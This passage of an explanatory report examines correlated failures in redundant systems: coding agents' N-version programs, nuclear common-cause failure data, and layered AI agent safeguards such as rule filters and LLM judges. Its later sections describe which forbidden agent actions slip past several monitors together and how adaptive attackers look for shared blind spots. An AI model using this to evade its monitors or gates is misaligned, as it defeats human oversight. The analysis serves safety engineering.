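*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment. The researchers gave the original missile specification to agents that used five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and 23 models. Each combination of tool and model tested wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts. Of those, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

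Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, whereas only 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently ($z = 29.2$).

The ratio of 3.7 understates how much the programs had in common. One bad program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps between it and the others account for about 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, against a prediction of 2.7. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of these pairs, the two programs were written in different languages, with different coding tools, or both, so the changes in method had not given them different weaknesses.

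Most of the overlap came from one mistake in two of the 15 conditions. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points are nearly in a line.

Another fault came from an ambiguity in the specification, which doesn't say which of two equivalent ways a program should use to measure an angle. The choice wouldn't matter with exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a comparison function with limited precision, so the two ways gave different results in borderline cases. Four of the students in 1986 had made a related mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves.

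Ron and colleagues trace the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and list the models' shared training data as another possible source. They suggest using such faults to find wording that needs repair. This would help with the angles but probably less with the circles, where the requirement is clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. They tested only one specification, with one program from each combination, so another run could give quite different counts.

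Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026) ran a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and kept only the solutions that passed three basic tests. For each pair of solutions, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. On ordinary tests, 66 percent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72 percent did.

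Whether solutions failed together depended most on the choice of model. Solutions from the same model did so more than solutions from different models, while prompt style made almost no difference. Solutions could also share a mistake without failing the same tests. On one problem, 34 partly correct solutions failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged.

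The calculation of chance overlap treats every test as equally difficult. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, uneven difficulty alone would produce some of the overlap beyond chance, even among solutions with no common training or habits. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models, though the overlap makes a vote less reliable by the same amount whatever its cause.

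### How much a vote still gains

The same experiments show that voting helps. The table gives the average number of failures per million inputs for one program and for a majority vote of three. The figures for the students and for NASA come from Knight and Leveson's reply.

| Programs | One program | Vote of three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students (1986) | 700 | 40 | About 18 times |
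| 20 in the NASA project | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| 48 by AI agents (2026) | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

Voting would have reduced failures far more if the programs had failed independently. With the same individual failure rates, a vote of three student programs would have failed on about one in a million inputs, and a vote of three agent-written programs on fewer than one in a million.

The agents' programs gained less from voting because so many of them failed on the same 419 or so inputs, where any two of them outvote a correct third. Most of their gain came from outvoting the one bad program, which accounted for 218 of the average 387 failures per program. Voting is still useful, because an owner does not know beforehand which program is bad. The worst group of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program, and 68 percent of groups of three never failed, compared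 with 56 percent of single programs.

These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues warn against treating them as guarantees. Some groups of three programs in the 1986 data were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which professional programmers worked to commercial standards. A second program took over when a check detected that the first had failed, and this masked about 70 percent of the failures.

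Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain a vote achieves. Let $R_1$ be the average share of problems that single programs solve completely, $R_{\text{vote}}$ the share that the vote solves, and $R_{\text{ind}}$ the share it would solve if failures were independent. They define redundancy effectiveness as

$$\frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_1}{R_{\text{ind}} - R_1}.$$

For example, if single programs solve 88 percent of problems, a vote solves 91 percent, and a vote would solve 94 percent if the programs failed independently, the effectiveness is 3/6, or 0.5.

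The measured effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs voting and 0.44 with five, so voting produced less than half of the expected gain in both cases. The share of problems solved rose from 88 percent to 90 percent with three programs and 91 percent with five. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 with three and 0.24 with five. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

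No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone solved 98 percent of the problems for which it had passed the basic tests, while its strongest combination with another model solved 97 percent. Similarly, in the missile experiment, none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI Codex failed. An owner who can identify the best model in advance may do better to use it alone. The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, and they were tested on contest problems, which are smaller and clearer than most real software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that clear problems should favour independent failures, and that messier ones would therefore probably produce more shared failures.

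### Two gates written from one policy document

Suppose the owner of the payments assistant adds the second gate, and a transfer goes through only if both gates allow it. How much the second gate helps depends on what caused the first gate's faults.

A second gate built by a separate team will catch most slips that only one team made. If only the first team typed the wrong variable name, the second gate blocks the transfer. About half of the faults in the 1986 programs were not shared between teams. The second gate will catch fewer of the failures on difficult requests, because both teams are likely to have trouble with a refund or a transfer at midnight.

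A second gate will catch almost none of the errors in the policy itself, such as a cap that doesn't mention currencies, because both teams build from the same document. All the experiments described here compared programs with a reference that the researchers assumed was correct, so their failure counts don't include such errors. Two gates built from one policy could therefore fail together more often than these experiments suggest.

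The owner can measure part of the overlap by sending both gates the same large set of forbidden requests. If each gate wrongly allows 100 of 100,000 requests and they fail independently, they should share 0.1 failures on average. If they share 10, the pair fails on one request in 10,000, which is ten times better than one gate but a hundred times worse than two independent gates. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes routinely measuring a ratio of this kind, where 1 means independence and higher values mean more shared failures than independence would produce.

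The correct answers for this test must come from someone who knows what the owner wants. If the owner looks only for requests on which the gates disagree, every shared mistake will count as a success. Disagreements are still worth collecting because each one reveals a fault in at least one gate or an unclear sentence in the policy.

An attacker can search for requests that both gates allow. The second gate makes this search harder because a flaw in only one gate is no longer enough. But once the attacker finds a shared flaw, the second gate adds no protection. The second gate can also block more legitimate payments. If each gate wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, the pair blocks between 1 and 2 percent, and the total is lower when more of the gates' errors are shared.

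Hiring another company, or using another vendor's AI agent, does not ensure that the gates have different weaknesses. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be separate in management and money and still license the same model, or use models trained on the same public code. The experiments with AI-written programs suggest that changing the model is worth more than changing the prompt or the language, but that even this leaves much of the overlap in place. (Whether AI judges share their errors in the same way is a separate matter, since a judge makes a fresh decision each time instead of running fixed code.)

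Giving the second gate a different job is a better way to get different weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues call this functional diversity, citing aircraft that measure speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. For the payments assistant, one gate could check each requested transfer against the cap, while the other reads the account balance from the bank and stops all payments once the balance has fallen by a set amount in a day. A currency error in the first gate would not affect the second, which does not use the requests.

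The owner could also have two people write separate policies from a description of the assistant's purpose, then compare the policies before anyone builds a gate. Knight and Leveson describe a project that did this with two formal specifications and used the inconsistencies between them to find and repair faults. They contrast it with another project in which one person wrote three specifications in three languages, so only the notation differed.

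Errors in a shared policy document matter most when a gate's code has already been proved to follow the policy, because most of the remaining faults are then in the document itself. Two programming teams would both work from that document, so a second policy author is likely to help more than a second programming team.

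## Common-cause failures in industrial systems

Power stations and chemical plants also install several copies of important equipment, and their engineers have recorded for decades how often the copies fail together. A reactor may have two cooling pumps when it needs only one, so that cooling continues if one does not start. The second pump helps less than expected if a single cause can stop both, such as a flood, a mistake in a maintenance procedure or a defective part used in both.

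### The beta factor

The simplest way to model this overlap uses the beta factor, $\beta$, which is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting its partners too. If each pump fails on a demand with probability $Q$, shared causes contribute $\beta Q$ and the pump's own faults contribute $(1-\beta)Q$. The basic model assumes that a shared cause stops every pump. The chance that two pumps both fail is then approximately

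$$\beta Q + \big[(1-\beta)Q\big]^2.$$

Suppose that each pump fails once in a thousand demands and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The two terms are

$$0.1 \times 0.001 = 10^{-4} \quad\text{and}\quad (0.9 \times 0.001)^2 = 8.1 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The two pumps therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. More than 99 percent of these joint failures come from the shared cause.

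Adding a third identical pump reduces only the second term, to about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. The total drops by less than 1 percent, whereas it would drop by a factor of a thousand if the pumps failed independently. Moving the second pump to another room would nearly halve the total if it halved $\beta$, which would be a much better use of the money. The risk can't fall below the shared term, just as it can't fall below $C$ in Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two reactor channels.

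### What the nuclear databases count

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates common-cause failure parameters for pumps, valves and other equipment from a database kept by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An event counts if two or more components in one system at one plant fail or deteriorate within a set period, from a single cause that could also affect the rest of the group. It doesn't count if the cause was the failure of equipment outside the components' defined boundary. For example, if two pumps stop because their shared power supply failed, the analyst has to model the power supply separately. The beta factor for pumps therefore covers only some of the causes that can make pumps fail together.

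For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the database lists about 340 independent failures and 4 common-cause events from 2006 to 2020. Ma and Kvarfordt estimate a beta factor of about 0.011, much lower than the 0.1 in the example. They also estimate that, in a group of three pumps, about 48 percent of the failures that affect at least two pumps affect all three.

A third pump is therefore more useful than the basic model implies. The table applies these estimates to pumps that each fail once in a thousand demands:

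| Pumps installed | All fail, if independent | All fail, basic model with $\beta = 0.1$ | All fail, US pump estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 85,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 480,000 |

With the US estimates, the second pump reduces the risk by a factor of 85, but the third and fourth each reduce it by only a little more than half.

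Some equipment is much more prone to joint failure. Travelling screens are moving meshes that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, and a storm that washes weed onto one screen will often wash it onto the next. When extreme conditions clog a screen in a pair, the estimated chance that both clog is 15 percent.

### How firm the estimates are

Four events are too few to estimate the pumps' beta factor precisely. Its 90 percent range runs from 0.0017 to 0.026, a factor of about fifteen.

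The count also depends on judgment, because many events involve damage short of complete failure. In an example from Ma and Kvarfordt, three components deteriorate together without failing outright, and an analyst might record this as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure. After such weighting and an adjustment for group size, the four pump events counted as about 1.35 double failures against about 145 single ones, a share of 0.9 percent. The published figure is higher because the method combines the pump data with a starting estimate of 2 percent, based on many kinds of equipment.

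Where data are scarcer, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the starting value. Only five US plants of one type have two or more turbine-driven pumps in their auxiliary feedwater systems, and these pumps had no recorded failures to start in the period, so their final estimate is the starting value.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that taking the starting estimate from similar equipment instead, with the same failure data, lowers the results for pumps and generators by 10 to 70 percent and at least doubles those for strainers. They also report that when a pump fails to start, the chance that the failure is a joint one is about 1 percent overall but 3.5 percent if the cause was environmental.

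*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a multinational database of 2,197 events from 209,430 group-years. A group-year is one set of similar components observed for a year. Every component in the group failed in 173 of these events, or about once in 1,200 group-years. Events of any severity occurred about once in 95 group-years.

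The countries don't all report minor damage the same way, and their plants differ in design and maintenance. Chatri and colleagues found significant differences within some of the pooled data and advise analysts to discard records that don't fit the plant they are studying. Their trial estimates for pumps and diesel generators were still close to other published values, which is some evidence that they have the right order of magnitude.

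The project's clearest finding is that complete failures came mostly from human actions in design or operation, not from manufacturing defects. The components in a group usually have the same maintenance procedure, often carried out by the same people, so a worker who misreads the procedure can repeat the mistake on every component. Chatri and colleagues suggest assigning different staff to different components, which requires no new equipment. In the US data, design was the most common cause of all events, while environment, human error and design were almost equally common causes of complete failures.

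### One fire, two sets of safety equipment

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole where cables passed through a wall. NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) explains that they held a candle flame to a temporary seal to check for air leaks, and the flame set the seal alight. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the workers' side, so air flowed through the leak towards the reactor building, and the fire spread there along the cables.

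The Browns Ferry plant had two sets of safety equipment, so that either could protect a reactor if the other failed. But cables for both sets ran through the area that burned. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the fire damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them related to safety. It lasted about seven and a half hours and disabled all of the first reactor's emergency core cooling systems and many of the second's, according to NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013).

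The operators prevented damage to the reactor by improvising. According to an NRC event sequence, they opened relief valves to lower the pressure, which allowed pumps from the ordinary water supply to feed the reactor. The valves later closed and cut off this supply until workers repaired them. A calculation that treated the two sets of safety equipment as independent would have left out both the danger from the cables and the ordinary pumps that helped save the reactor.

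An NRC special review group under Stephen Hanauer studied the lessons of the fire. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) noted that many things had become evident only because of the fire and its analysis. Shared causes are generally difficult to analyze in this way, because an analyst can include only those that someone has thought of.

### One program in two computers

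The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Lions, Lübeck and colleagues (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, traced the loss to two units that measured the rocket's position and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software.

Each unit's software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. The number exceeded that maximum and caused an error. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster early in its flight. The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine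 nozzles as far as they would go.

The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Its designers had kept it running early in the flight so that launch teams could quickly restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. They had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values could not grow large enough to cause one.

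The error led to the failure because the software was specified to shut the unit down after any such error. The designers had assumed that errors came from random hardware faults and that the backup would still be healthy. Lions and colleagues observe that this switched off two healthy units. The designers had planned for failures with a low $\beta$, but a design fault in identical software has a $\beta$ of 1. Lions and colleagues concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

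ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes more realistic tests and a rule that sensors should keep sending their best estimates. The sensor rule suits a rocket, which cannot stop in mid-air. Two identical payment gates can instead fail closed, blocking payments when they crash, but if they fail open, the same crash removes both safeguards.

### One wave, twelve generators

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The plant's diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site, where the ground around the four worst-affected reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The flood left one of the plant's 13 diesel generators able to supply power.

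Three of the generators were cooled by air instead of seawater, and the wave did not directly disable them. But two of them fed electrical panels in basements that had flooded, so their power could not reach the equipment that needed it. Air cooling had protected the generators from one shared cause of failure, but they still depended on panels that the same flood could disable.

The water also disabled batteries at some of the reactors. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, the design relied on batteries for up to eight hours while workers restored another power supply, but restoring one took nine days. Three reactor cores overheated and were damaged.

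The only generator that survived was an air-cooled machine at reactor 6. It stood on higher ground, and its electrical panels stayed dry. It supplied reactors 5 and 6, whose fuel remained intact. Separation therefore worked where it covered the whole route from the generator to the equipment it powered.

The Japanese parliament's investigation commission reported in 2012 that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO had not acted on this shared cause of failure, and a beta factor based on ordinary generator failures would not have revealed it. The US database also records events one reactor at a time, and Ma and colleagues say a limited study of failures across several reactors at one site is still to come.

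### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first large attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident was the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team drew diagrams of how individual failures could combine into an accident and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the study with the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures.

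Its team knew that multiplying failure rates could give far too low an answer. When they had no better information about how two failures were related, they used two limits. The lower limit assumed independence, and the upper limit assumed that the second component always failed with the first. They then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two limits multiplied together. For two pumps that each fail once in a thousand demands, this gives

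$$\sqrt{10^{-6} \times 10^{-3}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-5}.$$

This answer looks sensible, falling between the basic model's figure with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the figure from recent US data. But the formula doesn't account for the pumps' surroundings. It gives the same result for two pumps in one room as for two in separate buildings, so it can't show whether moving a pump would help.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the NRC. The group supported the study's general method and wanted regulators to use it more widely. But it could not tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It considered the treatment of common-cause failures inadequate and doubted that the list of possible accidents was complete. Other weaknesses tended to make the estimates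 too high, such as the difficulty of accounting for operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

The review criticized the Reactor Safety Study for stating the risk more precisely than the evidence allowed, but did not show that the study had underestimated it. The same criticism applies to an AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards and reports the product without a range that accounts for possible dependence between their failures.

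### When a layer may count

Chemical plants use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis. An engineer picks one accident, such as a tank overflowing, estimates how often its first cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each safeguard. Because the method depends on multiplication, a safeguard must pass several tests before the engineer may include it.

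The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, published the standard guide to layer of protection analysis in 2001. Under its rules, a protection layer must be able to prevent the accident by itself. It must be independent of the event that starts the accident and of every other layer in the calculation. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check by inspection or testing that it still works. Later guidance adds control over who can alter or disable a layer, and a review of any change to it.

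Suppose a tank overflows because its level gauge sticks. An alarm that reads the same gauge doesn't count as a layer of protection, because the stuck gauge also keeps the alarm from sounding. A separate float switch that closes the inlet valve can count. If a second switch closes the same valve, the two switches don't count as two full layers, because both fail if the valve jams.

The payments assistant's safeguards often fail such tests. A gate and a fraud monitor that read the same table of past transfers are like two safety systems that share a gauge. Two gates that rely on the same program to block a payment are like two safety systems that share a valve. If the assistant has permission to edit the gate's configuration, the gate fails the access-control test.

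These tests detect shared parts more reliably than shared people and habits. Two switches can be physically separate even though the same technician calibrates both from the same faulty instructions. Passing the tests justifies treating dependence as small, but it does not show that it is zero, and even an unlikely shared cause can be more probable than several independent failures happening at once.

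### Evidence that dependence can fall

After the Browns Ferry fire, US rules required plants to protect redundant safety circuits from a single fire. *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, describes three permitted ways to do this: a three-hour fire barrier, a one-hour barrier with smoke detectors and automatic suppression, or 20 feet of space free of combustible material, also with detectors and automatic suppression. These rules protect a plant only if it follows them, and NIRS alleges that the owner of Browns Ferry later relied on manual actions by its staff without submitting them for the legally required review.

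The number of common-cause events at US plants has fallen steeply:

| Period | All events per year | Complete failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Fewer reactors or better equipment in general could explain part of this, but the share of failures that were joint also fell. For groups of two components, Ma and Kvarfordt give a general estimate of 4.1 percent for 1991–2005 and 2.0 percent for 1997–2015. Since the two periods overlap, the underlying change may have been larger. Joint failures therefore seem to have declined faster than single ones, as we would expect if the defences against shared causes were working.

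The figures do not show which defences caused the decline. Analysts most often named better maintenance as the defence that could have prevented the recorded events. Their other leading answers were changes to the connections between components, closer monitoring and more varied equipment. Ma and colleagues point out that the decline makes future estimates harder, because there are so few new events to learn from.

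Even the older figure supports installing a second component. If 4 percent of a pump's failures also stop the other pump, two pumps that each fail once in a thousand demands fail together about once in 24,000. That is far more often than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent, but still about 24 times less often than one pump fails alone.

### From pumps to payment gates

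Much of this applies to software. Two gates on one server can fail together, as the two sets of cables did. An administrator who installs the same faulty update on both gates in one afternoon repeats the maintenance worker's mistake. Updating one gate a week before the other would give the owner a chance to notice the fault while the older version still works. The Fukushima generators are a reason to check everything each gate needs to work, including its login service, its data and the program that carries out its decisions.

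Beta factors for pumps do not carry over to software. Pumps have a low beta factor largely because most of their failures are individual, such as a burnt-out motor or a worn bearing. Software does not wear out, and Lions and colleagues write that it "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". A second copy of a gate helps if a server breaks down, but for flaws in the code $\beta$ is 1, as it was for Ariane 5's two units. Programs written by separate teams can have a lower $\beta$, though they still share many faults.

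The small record of digital failures in nuclear plants fits this pattern. The international database has only 10 events involving digital control equipment, but 5 of them disabled the whole group, compared with 8 percent of all events. Ten events are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and Chatri and colleagues plan to use them mainly for lessons about design.

Another difference is that AI control has to withstand attackers. A beta factor averages over the causes that happen to arise, such as a tsunami flooding a basement that contains electrical panels. An attacker deliberately searches for a request that gets past both gates, so the important quantity is how hard that request is to find, which no beta factor measures.

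The pump estimates also rely on 15 years of records from machines that changed slowly, whereas an owner may edit a gate's rules every week.

In some respects, though, software is easier to assess. A computer can test a gate more times than anyone can start a large pump. Even the best-maintained pump can fail, whereas a simple gate may have no flaw for its copies to share.

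## How independent are the safeguards around AI agents?

An owner can add safeguards to a gate, such as judges that review each proposed action and training that makes the model less likely to propose harmful ones. The usual argument for combining safeguards assumes that they fail independently. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes defence in depth as "creating layers of independent safeguards", so that if one layer fails, others can still prevent harm. It compares this with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are imperfect individually but substantially reduce infections together.

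The comparison is a good reason to use several layers, but it doesn't show that they are independent. For example, someone who avoids vaccines may also avoid masks. The passage doesn't report how often AI safeguards fail together.

A November update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) says that developers also use defence in depth to limit the impact of individual failures. According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI listed it in 2025 as a core principle of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind appealed to it when discussing misuse. The 2026 report says that developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike safety frameworks in aviation and nuclear power. A developer without such a limit has less reason to calculate a combined failure rate, and so less reason to measure how much its safeguards overlap.

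Few studies have measured how much the failures of AI safeguards overlap. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to the failure modes that AI safety techniques share. In October 2026, Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cited only one earlier study that had measured correlated failures within a stack of AI defences.

### Fixed rules and judges on the same actions

Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 proposed agent actions. Of these, 560 were labeled as forbidden, 379 as harmless, and 180 as deserving a warning. The forbidden actions included commands that would destroy data, expose passwords, or send private files to outsiders.

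One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules, each of which matched a pattern in the action's text. The other four were models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 forbidden actions, or 10.5 percent. They missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2 percent of the total, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their misses were independent.

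The rules alone missed 13.4 percent of the forbidden actions, slightly more than either judge. But only 7 actions, or 1.3 percent, got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Adding Haiku to Opus halved the number of forbidden actions that got through, while adding the rules to Opus cut it to about an eighth.

### Counting equivalent layers

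Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent layers. Let $P_{\text{joint}}$ be the share of forbidden actions that every layer misses, and let $g$ be the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. If $n$ independent layers each missed a share $g$, they would all miss a share $g^n$. Setting this equal to $P_{\text{joint}}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}.$$

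For Haiku and Opus, $g$ is simply 59/560, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(29/560)}{\ln(59/560)} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.32.$$

The two judges are therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. For the rules and Opus, $g$ is $\sqrt{0.134 \times 0.105} \approx 0.119$, and the same calculation gives 2.06 layers. A value above 2 means the pair had fewer joint misses than independence predicts, though here the difference is slight. But with only 7 joint misses, the 95 percent range is 1.72 to 2.48.

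The table gives the results for other combinations. Here, an action that a judge sends to a person for review counts as a miss.

| Safeguards | Equivalent layers | With the greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The right-hand column shows the lowest value that the layers' separate miss rates allow. This value is 1 when all the layers have the same miss rate and higher when the rates differ, because the best layer alone then does better than an average one. The last row is uncertain because only two actions were missed by all five safeguards.

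Four judges together caught fewer actions than the rules combined with any one judge. Yang also took each possible group of three judges and counted how many of the actions all three missed would be caught by the rules, and how many by the fourth judge. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22, with some actions counted in more than one group.

A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how much it added to the other safeguards. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all of its new catches were actions that all four judges already blocked. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of forbidden actions on its own, but it caught a few that had passed three judges.

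Choosing judges from different vendors made little difference. Pairs of Anthropic judges counted as 1.22 to 1.32 layers. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and tested it on 431 of the forbidden actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, with GPT-5.5 the lowest. Pairing it with the rules gave 1.83 layers.

GPT-5.5 and the Anthropic judges did slightly better, at 1.34 to 1.44. Yang does not treat this as evidence for mixing vendors, because the GPT-5.5 results came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version or settings.

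### Unfamiliar actions, hard cases and attackers

The rules performed well only on familiar kinds of actions. In two of Yang's three collections, they missed about 6 percent of forbidden actions. The rules' developers had tuned them on one of these collections and added rules after finding gaps with the other. The third collection covered cloud accounts, databases and software deployment, which the standard rules did not target, and the rules missed 46 of its 87 forbidden actions (52.9 percent).

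Independence is worth much less when a layer misses half of what it should catch. Suppose that a judge misses 10.5 percent of forbidden actions and a set of rules independently misses 52.9 percent. Together they would miss

$$0.105 \times 0.529 \approx 0.056,$$

or 5.6 percent, slightly more than Haiku and Opus missed together despite their correlated errors. In the third collection, pairs with the rules came out ahead of pairs of judges in at most one of 12 comparisons, depending on how review requests counted. Yang warns against concluding that a layer of text patterns is enough.

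The results were also weaker on another team's data. Yang tested the rules and the three Anthropic judges on 558 risky code snippets from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. All four missed most of the snippets. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means the greatest possible overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairs combining the rules with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. Combining the rules with a judge was still better than combining two judges, but the rules and judges no longer appeared to fail independently.

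Some of the overlap may come from actions that are hard for any safeguard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from the errors of the safeguards outside the pair. Difficulty explained between 32 and 62 percent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which of those safeguards Yang used and how review requests were counted. The rest may come from similar training or from differences in difficulty that this method did not detect.

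Yang's study did not establish that the rules and judges were independent, even on its own data. For each pair of the rules and a judge, Yang calculated an odds ratio: the odds that the judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. A ratio of 1 means no association. Yang planned to call a pair equivalent to independent if the data placed this ratio firmly between 0.5 and 2, but none of the four pairs met that standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90 percent range ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the data could not rule out a strong association.

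All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as evidence of independence because two judges that clearly shared errors also passed. The study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but there could still have been some.

No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the study. An attacker who knows which text patterns a safeguard looks for can try to write a harmful action that matches none of them, and the same text may also mislead a judge. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven chatbot safeguards against adaptive attacks and found that the safeguards did not fail independently, although the experiment could not show whether shared mechanisms were responsible.

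Yang also tested only one kind of fixed rule, text patterns, which use an action's wording to estimate whether it is dangerous. The payment gate instead adds up amounts and compares the total with a cap, so the study's miss rates do not apply to gates of that kind.

The judges can also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of 112 batches of actions. For 36 of those batches, the change showed only in a field that recorded the model used for each call. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, individual judges' miss rates changed considerably: Sonnet 5 had missed 95 forbidden actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were still worth 1.88 to 2.18.

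### When a judge asks for human review

The safeguards could return four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send to a person for review. A review request prevents harm only if a person is available and refuses the action. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so scored every result twice, counting a review verdict once as a catch and once as a miss.

GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 forbidden actions, much more often than the other safeguards. The choice of scoring reversed five of Yang's conclusions:

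| Question | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| How often does GPT-5.5 miss? | 1.4%, the best judge | 9.8%, an ordinary judge |
| How strongly do its misses correlate with other judges' misses? | 0.15–0.25, the weakest correlations | At least 0.33, similar to the others |
| How many actions does it catch that the three Anthropic judges miss? | 21 | 13 |
| Does a pair with the rules beat a pair of judges? | Clearly in 6 of 12 comparisons | Clearly in all 12 |
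| How many layers is it worth with an Anthropic judge? | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

Each of these changes made GPT-5.5 look less useful, though "reversed" is too strong for some of them, since GPT-5.5 still caught 13 additional actions under the stricter scoring. In the last row, counting review as a miss also halved its apparent advantage over pairs of Anthropic judges, which is another reason to doubt that mixing vendors helped.

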